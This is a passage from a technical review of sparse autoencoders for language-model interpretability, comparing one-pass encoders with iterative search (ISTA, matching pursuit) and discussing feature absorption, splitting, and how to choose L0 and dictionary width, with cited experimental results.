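
Two ordinary layers can compute $z_1$, although no single dot product can. A neuron in the first layer can compute $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_1 - r_2)$ and add it to the residual stream. A neuron in the next layer can compute $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_1 - r_3 - u)$, and $\tfrac{2}{3}(u + v)$ equals $z_1$ exactly. For $x = a_1 + a_2$, $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 1.5, so $z_1$ is 1. For feature 1 alone at half strength, $u$ is 0.75 and $v$ is 0, so $z_1$ is 0.5.

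Such corrections require extra neurons. Here only two other features can interfere with a given feature, whereas a feature in a language model may overlap noticeably with hundreds. A model might make these corrections for a few important features, but it is unlikely to make them for all of them.

The search also depends on an assumption, in this case that feature values are never negative. If negative values are allowed, the sparsest code for the same activation is (0, 0, −1), because $a_1 + a_2 = -a_3$. That code reconstructs $x$ perfectly with one active feature but gives the wrong value for all three features. A search recovers the feature values that produced an activation only if its assumptions about the features are correct, and nobody can check those assumptions directly in a trained network.

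### How the search works, and what one pass loses

A common form of search keeps the write directions $W_d$ fixed and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_d f\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

over the code $f$, separately for every activation. This is almost the SAE's training loss, but here the code itself is adjusted instead of an encoder. The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with $f = 0$ and, for nonnegative codes, repeats the update

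$$f \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f + \eta\, W_d^\top (x - W_d f) - \eta\lambda\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Each step decodes the current code, subtracts the result from the activation, reads what is left along every write direction, and adds those readings to the code.

In the example, with $\eta = 1$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the first step gives the one-pass code, (0.5, 0.5, 0), which accounts for half of $x$. The remaining half has readings of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5, so the second step gives (0.75, 0.75, 0). The third gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and the values approach (1, 1, 0). A larger penalty lowers this limit, to (0.8, 0.8, 0) when $\lambda = 0.1$. FISTA speeds up the search by adding momentum to the steps. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say it usually takes 100 to 300 steps per activation.

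*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that $K$ steps of ISTA amount to a network of $K$ stacked layers. With trained weights, 10 to 20 of these layers can match the quality of more than 100 ordinary steps. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) interprets ReLU-like deep networks as running such algorithms. A network with many layers therefore has enough depth for a search. Width is the harder constraint, because each step of ISTA has to store the whole code, and no transformer layer has a million neurons to hold the values of a million features.

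An SAE's encoder is trained to predict a good code in one pass, so it doesn't have to run a new search for each input. Statisticians call this *amortised inference* because the computation spent on training is shared across all future inputs. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the code the encoder predicts and the best code a search could find.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap cannot be zero when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. The proof covers any encoder that takes dot products and then applies a nonlinear function to each one, and it holds even when there are enough dimensions for a search to succeed. In the three-feature example, an exact reading of feature 1 must ignore the other two features, but no nonzero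 read direction in a plane can do that, as with "cat", "happy" and "question". Applying a nonlinear function to the dot product cannot separate the features again.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related result for features that are randomly on or off and activations that contain some noise. If a feature's write direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single dot product gives the exact probability that the feature is on. They give the example of a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, by an amount that depends on how wet the lawn is. A fixed weighted sum of the two observations cannot capture that dependence.

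On the question of what later layers can read, these theorems support the worry of Bricken and colleagues at least as much as they support the case for more powerful encoders that is sometimes drawn from them. A neuron in the next layer also applies a nonlinear function to one dot product, so it has the same limit. The theorems do not cover TopK encoders, in which the readings of other features help to decide whether a feature stays active. An ordinary MLP neuron cannot do this, so the resemblance between SAEs and MLP layers does not hold for one of the most popular SAE designs.

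O'Neill and colleagues replied that the "too strong" argument may be over-conservative, because a transformer's activations are the product of many rounds of attention and MLP computation. That reason shows that earlier layers can write complicated things, but it doesn't show that later layers can read them.

Their experiment on GPT-2 small leaves the same question open. They used 406 million tokens to train an ordinary SAE and one with an extra hidden layer in its encoder. With about 40 active features per token in each, the SAE with the deeper encoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.051, compared with 0.062 for the ordinary one. GPT-4 then wrote descriptions of 200 features from each dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4 used them to predict which texts would activate each feature. The predictions were about equally accurate for both dictionaries. The deeper encoder therefore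 did not make the features noticeably harder to describe, but the test did not measure whether GPT-2 used them.

### Dictionaries trained with a multi-step encoder

A search can also be part of training, so that the dictionary adapts to it. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE whose encoder uses matching pursuit, a greedy search from signal processing. The encoder picks the write direction with the largest dot product with the activation, records that dot product as the feature's value, and subtracts the feature's contribution. The next step repeats this on the remainder. Each dot product is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends nonlinearly on the original activation. The method can therefore find features that are "nonlinearly accessible", meaning that no single linear map extracts them.

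On the three-feature example, matching pursuit does better than one pass but still gets the values wrong. Features 1 and 2 tie at the first step, so suppose it picks feature 1 and records 0.5. Feature 2 then has a reading of 0.75, and after two steps the code is (0.5, 0.75, 0), although both features have the same value. This happens because the encoder does not correct the first value after finding the second feature, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen values after each step and would reach (1, 1, 0) here.

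Matching pursuit's greedy order suits hierarchical concepts. Costa and colleagues made artificial data from 11 parent concepts and nine child concepts, which belonged to three of the parents. Ordinary SAEs tended to merge a child's direction with its parent's. Matching pursuit kept the levels separate and also preserved the similarity among siblings, as long as that similarity was not too high. On four vision models, it reconstructed activations more accurately than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. In models that represent images and captions in a shared space, such as OpenAI's CLIP, ordinary SAEs mostly learned features that fire on either images or text, while matching pursuit found many that fire on both.

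These shared features may well be real regularities in the activations, but Costa and colleagues did not test whether the models use them. It would be hard to argue that CLIP does, because it compares an image with a caption by taking the dot product of their vectors, and no later layers follow that could read the features in several steps.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested a five-step encoder modelled on ISTA. They asked whether two training runs on the same data find the same features, which is a minimum requirement if the features are supposed to be the model's own. The table compares two versions of their SAE that differ only in the encoder. Overlap is the share of active features on which two runs agree after their dictionaries are matched.

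| Data | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent directions | one pass | 0.318 | 0.487 |
| Artificial, independent directions | five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M activations | one pass | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M activations | five steps | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the five-step encoder solved the problem almost completely. On Pythia, a real language model, it still reconstructed activations better than the one-pass encoder, but two runs agreed with each other less. Running orthogonal matching pursuit on the dictionaries learned with the one-pass encoder also raised the overlap on artificial data, from 0.487 to 0.913, but lowered it on Pythia, from 0.526 to 0.472.

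Nelson and colleagues attribute the five-step encoder's instability to training difficulties. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, do not each have a single sparse code. In that case, a more powerful encoder would use its extra flexibility to fit details differently from one run to the next. Either way, success on artificial data is weak evidence that iterative search finds a real model's variables.

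Later layers benefited from the five-step encoder's better reconstructions. When Nelson and colleagues replaced Pythia's own activations with the reconstructions, the model's prediction loss was 3.906 with the five-step encoder and 4.003 with one pass. This tests the reconstruction as a whole, not the individual features.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

A poor code can come from a bad search or from wrong write directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed experiments to separate these two causes. They made artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 features, typically with ten active at once, and used a random matrix to mix the features into fewer dimensions. The task was to predict from the code whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

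The test used new combinations of familiar features. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in testing. A predictor that had isolated feature 1 would still work, but one that had learned to recognise the features that appeared with it in training would fail.

FISTA with the true write directions was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size, so the activations contained the information and a search could extract it. With up to 500 features, a method that alternates between FISTA and updates to its own dictionary also did well, reaching 92% compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

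Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with FISTA and kept the decoders. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and the best-matching entries of the code. The original encoders mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4, and so did FISTA on the same decoders, whether it started from zero or from the SAE's code. The alternating method, which had learned its own dictionary, scored between 0.75 and 0.95. The SAEs had learned the wrong write directions. The lengths of those directions were nearly right, and correcting the small differences changed nothing.

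The paper therefore concludes that the dictionary, not the inference step, is the bottleneck. A search cannot recover a feature whose write direction is missing from the dictionary. The finding has exceptions. With 100 features, TopK SAEs learned nearly correct directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and their codes scored about 0.87 even on new combinations. Swapping in FISTA also helped somewhat when its penalty was better chosen. With 5,000 features, this raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below what the true dictionary allowed.

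The alternating method also failed at that size, learning directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as a sign that dictionary learning becomes much harder at scale. The amount of data may be part of the explanation. With 5,000 features and 5,000 training examples, each with ten active features, a typical feature was active in only about ten examples. Language-model dictionaries are trained on far more data. But more data was not enough for the SAEs with 100 features, whose scores levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 or fell as the training set grew to 100,000 examples.

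Better encoding still helps when the dictionary's directions are right. O'Neill and colleagues ran the complementary experiment, using the true dictionary and varying only the encoder. With 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active, an encoder with a hidden layer recovered the codes nearly 10% better than a one-pass encoder, and a search that started from the SAE's code did best.

A deeper encoder cannot fully replace iterative search, however. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a 256-unit hidden layer to an SAE's encoder in a three-feature example, the encoder recovered the feature combinations used in training almost perfectly. But it assigned every activation from the held-out combination to one of those training combinations. Iterative search avoids this learned bias because it solves each activation from scratch.

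*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that most of the shortfall of its compressed dictionaries on two language models came from the encoder. In the most compressed setting, replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit raised the recovered share of the model's prediction performance by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. This need not contradict Barin-Pacela and colleagues' finding about the bottleneck, because they measured whether codes matched the true features, whereas the Expander experiments measured how well the reconstructions served the rest of the model. A search can rebuild an activation closely from wrong directions, so it can improve reconstructions without finding better features.

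### What happens on real language models

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes to perform eight text-classification tasks, such as telling news topics or programming languages apart. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
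| SAE code | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| FISTA code with its own learned dictionary | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, the FISTA codes beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. On Pythia, the advantage is only 0.17 points, about the size of the variation between runs, and the dictionaries were trained on just 50,000 tokens. The experiment shows that a search is practical with 16,384 features. It provides little evidence about the failure on new combinations, because no public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural text. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because the two methods used different dictionaries. Like any probe, these classifiers can't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

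Vafaii and colleagues come closer to testing whether later layers can use the features. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It infers how likely each feature is to be on through repeated steps in which overlapping features suppress one another, and it learns its dictionary with updates designed to keep rare features from lagging behind common ones. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with RAVEL, a benchmark that intervenes on the running model to try to change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in. A method scores well if the model's answers about that attribute change and its answers about the entity's other attributes stay the same.

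With 524,288 features, BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens. Google's released SAE of the same width, trained on 8 billion tokens, scored about 0.756. These scores measure effects on the unchanged model, so BeFOND's features evidently give better control over variables that Gemma uses. But another iterative method, which learned its dictionary with the standard optimiser Adam, scored 0.685, below the one-pass SAE, so iteration alone does not explain the gain. The way BeFOND learns its dictionary probably accounts for much of it.

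Other results that Vafaii and colleagues summarise are similarly mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, David Chanin found in 2025 that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs but did worse when classifiers could use only a few features, and he advised against using them as a first choice. Sun and colleagues found in 2026 that extra ISTA steps on an existing dictionary improved reconstruction but barely changed classification. But iterative inference made interventions more selective on Pythia-160M.

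Searches are also slow. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a trained encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens per second on one graphics processor, while orthogonal matching pursuit processed about 13,000. Someone building a dictionary today is usually better off improving the write directions. A one-pass encoder can then process most of the text, and a search on a small sample can show where the encoder's codes are wrong. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses a search in roughly this way, despite raising doubts about features that only a search can find. Its search ignores the encoder, keeps the decoder fixed, and varies the number of active features, which gives a range of sparsity levels without retraining.

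### Testing whether the model uses what only a search finds

None of these studies tests whether a language model uses the particular values that a search recovers and a one-pass encoder misses. BeFOND's interventions are the closest to such a test, but they evaluate whole sets of features, most of which a one-pass encoder might also have found.

A direct test would compare activations on which the two kinds of code disagree. In the three-feature example, $0.5\,a_1$ and $a_1 + a_2$ give feature 1 the same one-pass reading of 0.5, while a search gives it 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. An experimenter could construct many such pairs for a language model, insert them into the running network, and measure an effect specific to feature 1, such as the probability of the words that feature 1 promotes when added alone. If the effect follows the search's value, the later layers compute something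 like that value, but if it follows the dot product, the one-pass code better describes what the model reads.

The activation $a_1 + a_2$ also contains feature 2, so the experiment would need companion features that have no effect of their own on the chosen words, or the experimenter would have to measure that effect and subtract it. The one-pass reading should use the best read direction available. Otherwise, the search could do better just because the encoder was badly trained.

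Another check would be to measure how deep in the network the search's value appears. Each neuron in the next MLP layer depends on a single dot product, so it cannot track that value exactly in cases like the three-feature example. If the network recovers the value, it should appear only in that layer's summed output or in later layers.

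## Choosing the sparsity and the number of features

With any encoder, researchers must choose the dictionary's width (its number of features) and its L0. Both settings trade accuracy against simplicity. When several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, the settings also influence which one training finds, and that dictionary may not match what later layers read.

### Composed and factored features

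Suppose a network's activation for a red square is the sum of a "red" direction and a "square" direction. A dictionary can represent it with two *factored* features, "red" and "square", or with one *composed* feature, "red square". Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but a sparsity penalty favours the composed version because it uses one active feature instead of two.

That changes when more is active at once. If an input contains $k$ colours and $k$ shapes, the factored code has $2k$ active features, while a composed code with one feature for every pairing has $k^2$:

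| Colours and shapes present ($k$ of each) | Factored code | Composed code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

So sparsity favours "red square" when $k$ is 1, makes no difference when $k$ is 2, and favours factoring when $k$ is 3.

The figure of $k^2$ assumes a one-pass encoder, which computes the same value for all nine pairings and so cannot leave any out. An iterative search could match each colour with a single shape and rebuild the activation from only three composed features. The L1 penalty is also lower for the composed dictionary at every $k$, as it was with "happy cat". If all the directions are perpendicular and every value is 1, the penalty is $2k$ for the factored code and $\sqrt{2}\,k$ for the composed code. A dictionary trained with an L1 penalty could therefore describe the same activations differently from one with a fixed number of active features.

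Composed features also have disadvantages. They take up more of the dictionary, since 100 colours and 100 shapes need 10,000 composed features but only 200 factored ones. Each composed feature also represents its colour and shape in a fixed proportion, so it cannot by itself represent a vivid red with a faint square outline. Factored features fit better when the strengths of the colour and the shape vary independently.

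None of this depends on the later layers. The activations and the training loss would be the same whether neurons in those layers read "red", "square", the combination, or all three.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers see this as one case of a general problem. A method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation finds features of the activations. These features summarise the statistics of the data at that layer and need not be model features. Activation features and model features can differ in at least three other ways.

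Activations can contain patterns that the network does not use. For example, a network's two input numbers might always fall on some complicated curve, even though the network processes them as unrelated. The activations would still contain the curve, and a dictionary would use some of its features to represent it.

Even when a network uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently than the dictionary does. A dictionary of 500 features might cut a curve in ten dimensions into 500 short pieces, while the later layers read it through 100 directions that separate points coarsely along most of the curve and finely on the few stretches that matter for the output.

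Activations also contain by-products of computation. Suppose ten neurons approximate the function $x^2$, and the next layer reads one weighted sum of their outputs. Changes in the nine directions perpendicular to the weight vector don't affect that sum. The objective used to train a dictionary on the ten outputs doesn't favor the weighted sum over these other directions. In a large layer, where thousands of such groups share neurons, the by-products could look interpretable because they are active on the same inputs as the result.

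Critics of this argument reply that a different level of detail is not a mistake. If "red square" and "red circle" cover everything red, adding their effects gives the effect of "red", and a person still learns that the network represents redness. Defenders answer that individual neurons would pass the same test, because they describe the activation perfectly and can be combined to recover any model feature. This comparison goes a little too far, since people can understand "red square" and mostly can't understand a neuron. Still, the defenders are right that something is missing, because anyone who has to consult the later layers to know which learned features to add has not found the model features from the activations alone.

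Another reply is that interventions can expose features the network does not use, because changing them should not affect the output. This works for the unused curve. It works less well for a composed feature, or for a direction merely close to the one the network reads, because changing either does affect the output. Some critics would therefore use information from other layers during training, although it is disputed whether transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, avoid these problems. The argument concerns what can go wrong, and its proponents accept that it does not prove that dictionaries trained on a single layer are useless.

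### One activation, two bases

There may be no single right dictionary. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals as directions in a 50-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits could read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others could read the attributes, for instance to work out whether a furry animal might trigger an allergy. Both the animals and the attributes would be model features, because later weights would read each with one dot product.

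In an example with two attributes, let "furry" be (1, 0), "small" be (0, 1) and "rabbit" be (0.6, 0.8). The activation for a rabbit is then (0.6, 0.8), and its dot products with the three directions are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If a dictionary contained all three features and used these dot products as their values, its reconstruction would be (1.2, 1.6), twice the activation. Halving the values makes the reconstruction exact, but then none of them equals the dot product that a circuit reads. The rabbit circuit would appear to get half of its input from "rabbit" and the other half from "furry" and "small".

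In the full model, a dictionary of animals makes the fact-lookup circuits simple but gives the allergy circuit up to 1,000 small connections. A dictionary of attributes simplifies the allergy circuit, but every circuit that looks up an animal then needs 50 connections. Optimizing for sparsity would select the animal dictionary because it has one active feature instead of 50, and half of the circuits would then be hard to follow.

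The model in this example cannot represent an elephant apart from an elephant's usual attributes, so one could argue that the attributes are the real units. But a description in terms of attributes alone would omit the circuits that read the elephant direction. The conflict would probably remain even if each animal also had its own random component in 50 extra dimensions. The example is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how often circuits in a trained model read the same activations in different bases. If this is common, methods that start from the circuits, such as decomposing the weights, have an advantage because they do not require a single basis.

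### Splitting and absorption

Most of the evidence from real models concerns general concepts and their special cases. As dictionaries get wider, a feature for mathematics may be replaced by separate features for algebra and geometry, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a token. They used Google's released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and measured how well a feature detects a letter by its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. In one dictionary, the letter L had split into one feature for lower-case "l" and one for upper-case "L". A classifier that used both did clearly better than one that used either alone. Such a split does little harm, because anyone who finds both features can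 combine them.

*Absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should, and a more specific feature represents the general concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues first produced it with four artificial features on perpendicular directions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "labrador" occurs only with "dog". The SAE learned one feature that was active only when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, and another that output the sum of both directions.

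As with the red square, a single feature for the sum has a lower L1 penalty than two separate features. If the general direction $p$ and the specific direction $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the general feature can avoid activating on the special case by using the read direction $p - c$, whose dot product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$. The cat neuron avoided responding to "happy" in the same way, but here the learned feature fails to activate on inputs that do contain its concept.

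In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma, one learned feature detected tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although Gemma can spell that word. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its write direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

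Chanin and colleagues then ablated features to measure their effect on whether Gemma named the right first letter. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect, but the effect disappeared when they first removed the S direction from that feature. On this token, then, the later layers were using the general variable, which the dictionary had stored inside a feature with a different label. Since the S direction is still in the reconstruction, the later layers and a refitted readout need not lose anything. But the information is not all in one feature, which matters to anyone who relies on a single learned feature to detect every instance of, say, deceptive text.

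Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low, because the measure counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. The measure also cannot be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma, by which point attention has copied the letter to another token.

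### Why the objective breaks up hierarchies

Absorption is a consequence of the training objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that every local optimum of the L1 loss must satisfy, assuming an ideal encoder. For two features whose lowest value is zero, let $\theta$ be the angle between their write directions and $\mu_2$ the average value of feature 2. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range that

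$$\frac{z_2 - \mu_2}{\mu_2}$$

covers on the inputs where feature 1 is off. (With more features, the cosines form a vector, which must lie in the convex hull of the corresponding data points.) The ratio is −1 when feature 2 is off and 1 when it has twice its average value. Suppose feature 2 takes both of these values while feature 1 is off, and the same holds with the two exchanged. The range then covers everything from −1 to 1, and the pair is stable at any angle. Sparse, independent features easily pass this test.

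Now let feature 1 be "dog" and feature 2 be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to the single point −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two directions must be identical. Therefore, a dictionary cannot be optimal if it has distinct features for "dog" and "labrador" and each is active exactly when it should be.

A small change to the dictionary shows why. If we lower the value of "dog" by a small amount $\varepsilon$ on every labrador and add the missing piece to what the labrador feature writes, the reconstruction stays the same. The labrador feature's value has to rise by about $\varepsilon\cos\theta$, because its write direction must keep length 1, so the L1 penalty falls by about $\varepsilon(1 - \cos\theta)$. Repeating the step keeps lowering the loss until "dog" is inactive on labradors. This works only because "dog" starts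 out active on every labrador. If it were inactive on some of them, reconstructing those exactly would require a negative value of "dog", which isn't allowed.

Splitting and absorption both produce features that exclude one another. Absorption leaves a feature that means "a dog, but none of the breeds with their own features". The derivation doesn't refer to later layers, so it applies equally to a network that reads "dog" and "labrador" with two separate neurons. If a dictionary has no general feature, that is therefore not evidence that the network lacks one.

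Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 active features on text like the training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly because a pair of features had become hierarchical. For example, one feature responded to islands and beaches in ordinary text but to deeply nested indentation in code, where another feature for stray spaces was always active too.

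The L1 loss also sets no natural limit on splitting. If an input activates two features, a new feature that points at that input can replace both and lower the loss. With enough features, the optimal dictionary has one feature for each distinct direction from the decoder's offset to a data point, except for points too close to the offset to be worth encoding. Even a single variable gets two learned features with opposite write directions if it is active more than half of the time, although a later layer could read it with one dot product.

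### What happens when L0 is too low

Features can get mixed even without a hierarchy. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ have perpendicular directions and value 1, $b$ is present on 40% of the inputs with $a$, and the code has room only for $a$'s learned feature. If that learned feature writes exactly $a$, the average squared error on these inputs is 0.4, because the reconstruction omits $b$ when it is present. Writing $a + 0.4b$ lowers the error to 0.24, but the learned feature then writes the wrong amount of $b$ on every input with $a$.

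Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) observed this in trained SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong*. In artificial data with five features, two active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Each feature that tended to occur with feature 0 picked up some of feature 0's direction. When they made the correlation negative, the features picked up a negative amount of that direction. In a language model, a "French poetry" feature could similarly include a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" direction because the two rarely occur together.

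With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which here would make the wrong dictionary look better. Setting L0 too high did less damage because many features were still correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and decreased to 11 also learned the right features, but one whose L0 started at 2 and increased never fully recovered.

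A dictionary with too few features has a similar problem. It blends correlated features together, which Chanin and a different group of co-authors called *feature hedging*. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more common, so width alone cannot solve both problems.

### Whether general features return in larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting eventually stops, so scaling up dictionaries does not only produce finer fragments. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with enough variation in their strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that describes all the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. Larger dictionaries should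 then recover more of the list, starting with the most common features, if their L0 is suitable.

In tests on two models that turn a text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. Some general features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in larger ones. The table shows how often one learned feature was active on words that start with "a", grouped by their first two letters.

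| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The larger dictionaries also had more active features, up to 128 compared with 32 for the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the higher number too, the dip disappeared. This suggests that much of what people attribute to width comes from a tight limit on active features.

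This result is compatible with Dorrell's finding that hierarchies are never stable, because the two results concern different penalties. Moving a little of "dog" into "labrador" slightly reduces an L1 penalty, but it doesn't reduce the number of active features until "dog" is completely inactive. One feature can then replace both without error only if their strengths keep a fixed ratio, which the assumption about variation rules out. First letters may be closer to the fixed-ratio case. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK dictionaries, so limiting the number of active features doesn't always prevent it.

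The experiments also provide little evidence about later layers, because Peng and colleagues decomposed the models' final output vectors, which no further layers read. They suggest testing the residual stream next. Even if the sparse description is unique, a model's circuits could still read combinations of the features in it, as in the animal example.

### What training actually finds

These theories describe the best dictionaries for a given objective, but training may not reach them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained plain L1 autoencoders on artificial activations with 256 features in 64 dimensions, some of them in parent-child pairs. None of the 200 main runs recovered the full dictionary, and none merged a child with its parent in the way the theory predicts. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure gave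 the same result, although a third of them had too few features to succeed.

Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in the main runs a typical true direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73 with the nearest learned one, and the codes had 12 to 28 times as many active features as the data. A stronger penalty helped up to a point, after which the directions got worse and the codes became denser. Training for twice as long in the best setting changed almost nothing.

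This experiment was hard for a one-pass encoder because, with about eight features active in 64 dimensions, random interference has a standard deviation of about 0.54, while the features have values between 1 and 2. Plascencia also left out the refinements that most current SAEs use. The experiment shows that neither a low reconstruction error nor a strong sparsity penalty guarantees correct features, but because of these conditions, it does not show that dictionaries for language models are this bad.

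*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the loss. When a dictionary has more features than the data has, some solutions reconstruct very sparse data without error even though none of their features matches a true one. Training can also get stuck. In the paper's smallest example, one learned feature responds to two unrelated true features and outputs their average, while a second learned feature is never active. Small adjustments to the first do not reduce the error, and the second receives no training signal. This helps explain why restarting unused features during training improves SAEs.

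### Setting L0 and width

Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it indirectly. They train several dictionaries with different L0 values and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of write directions in each. This average should rise if a low L0 causes features to mix in pieces of one another. In their artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few learned features also worked best at around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

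The number 200 is not a universal target. On Gemma, the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of the same model and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though with large differences between letters. The method also relies on the model's own write directions being nearly perpendicular. The directions in Prieto and colleagues' circle of months are not, so a dictionary that reproduced the circle correctly would score worse.

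A single L0 can also be too high for some features and too low for others, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of both at an L0 of 750. This is an argument for JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each feature its own threshold and sets values below it to zero. At high L0, classifiers limited to a few features did much better with JumpReLU dictionaries than with dictionaries that use a shared threshold. On artificial data, JumpReLU dictionaries reached roughly the correct L0 under a wide range of sparsity penalties.

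The number of features that ever activate matters more than the dictionary's nominal width. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives figures for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of about 20. In these figures, "loss increase" is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the model's original activations.

| Width | JumpReLU: features in use | JumpReLU: loss increase | TopK: features in use | TopK: loss increase |
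|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 62% | 0.579 | 99.8% | 0.521 |
| 16,384 | 41% | 0.450 | 98.6% | 0.353 |
| 65,536 | 22% | 0.378 | 90.3% | 0.276 |

Making the JumpReLU dictionary 16 times wider gave less than six times as many working features. Doubling the L0 of the narrowest one to about 40 reduced its loss increase to 0.365, slightly below that of the widest dictionary at the lower L0. For TopK, extra width helped more than raising L0 did. If a large share of features is unused, it therefore makes sense to reduce that share or raise L0 before widening the dictionary.

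A reasonable procedure is to start with a high L0, lower it until just before the similarity between write directions jumps, and repeat this at two or three dictionary widths. If a general feature disappears as the dictionary gets wider, raising L0 is the first thing to try. If the feature doesn't return, a linear probe for the concept can find the inputs it misses, and the features active on those inputs may have absorbed it. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses another warning sign, the average similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour. A high average suggests that the dictionary contains composed features that share a part, such as "red square" and "red circle".

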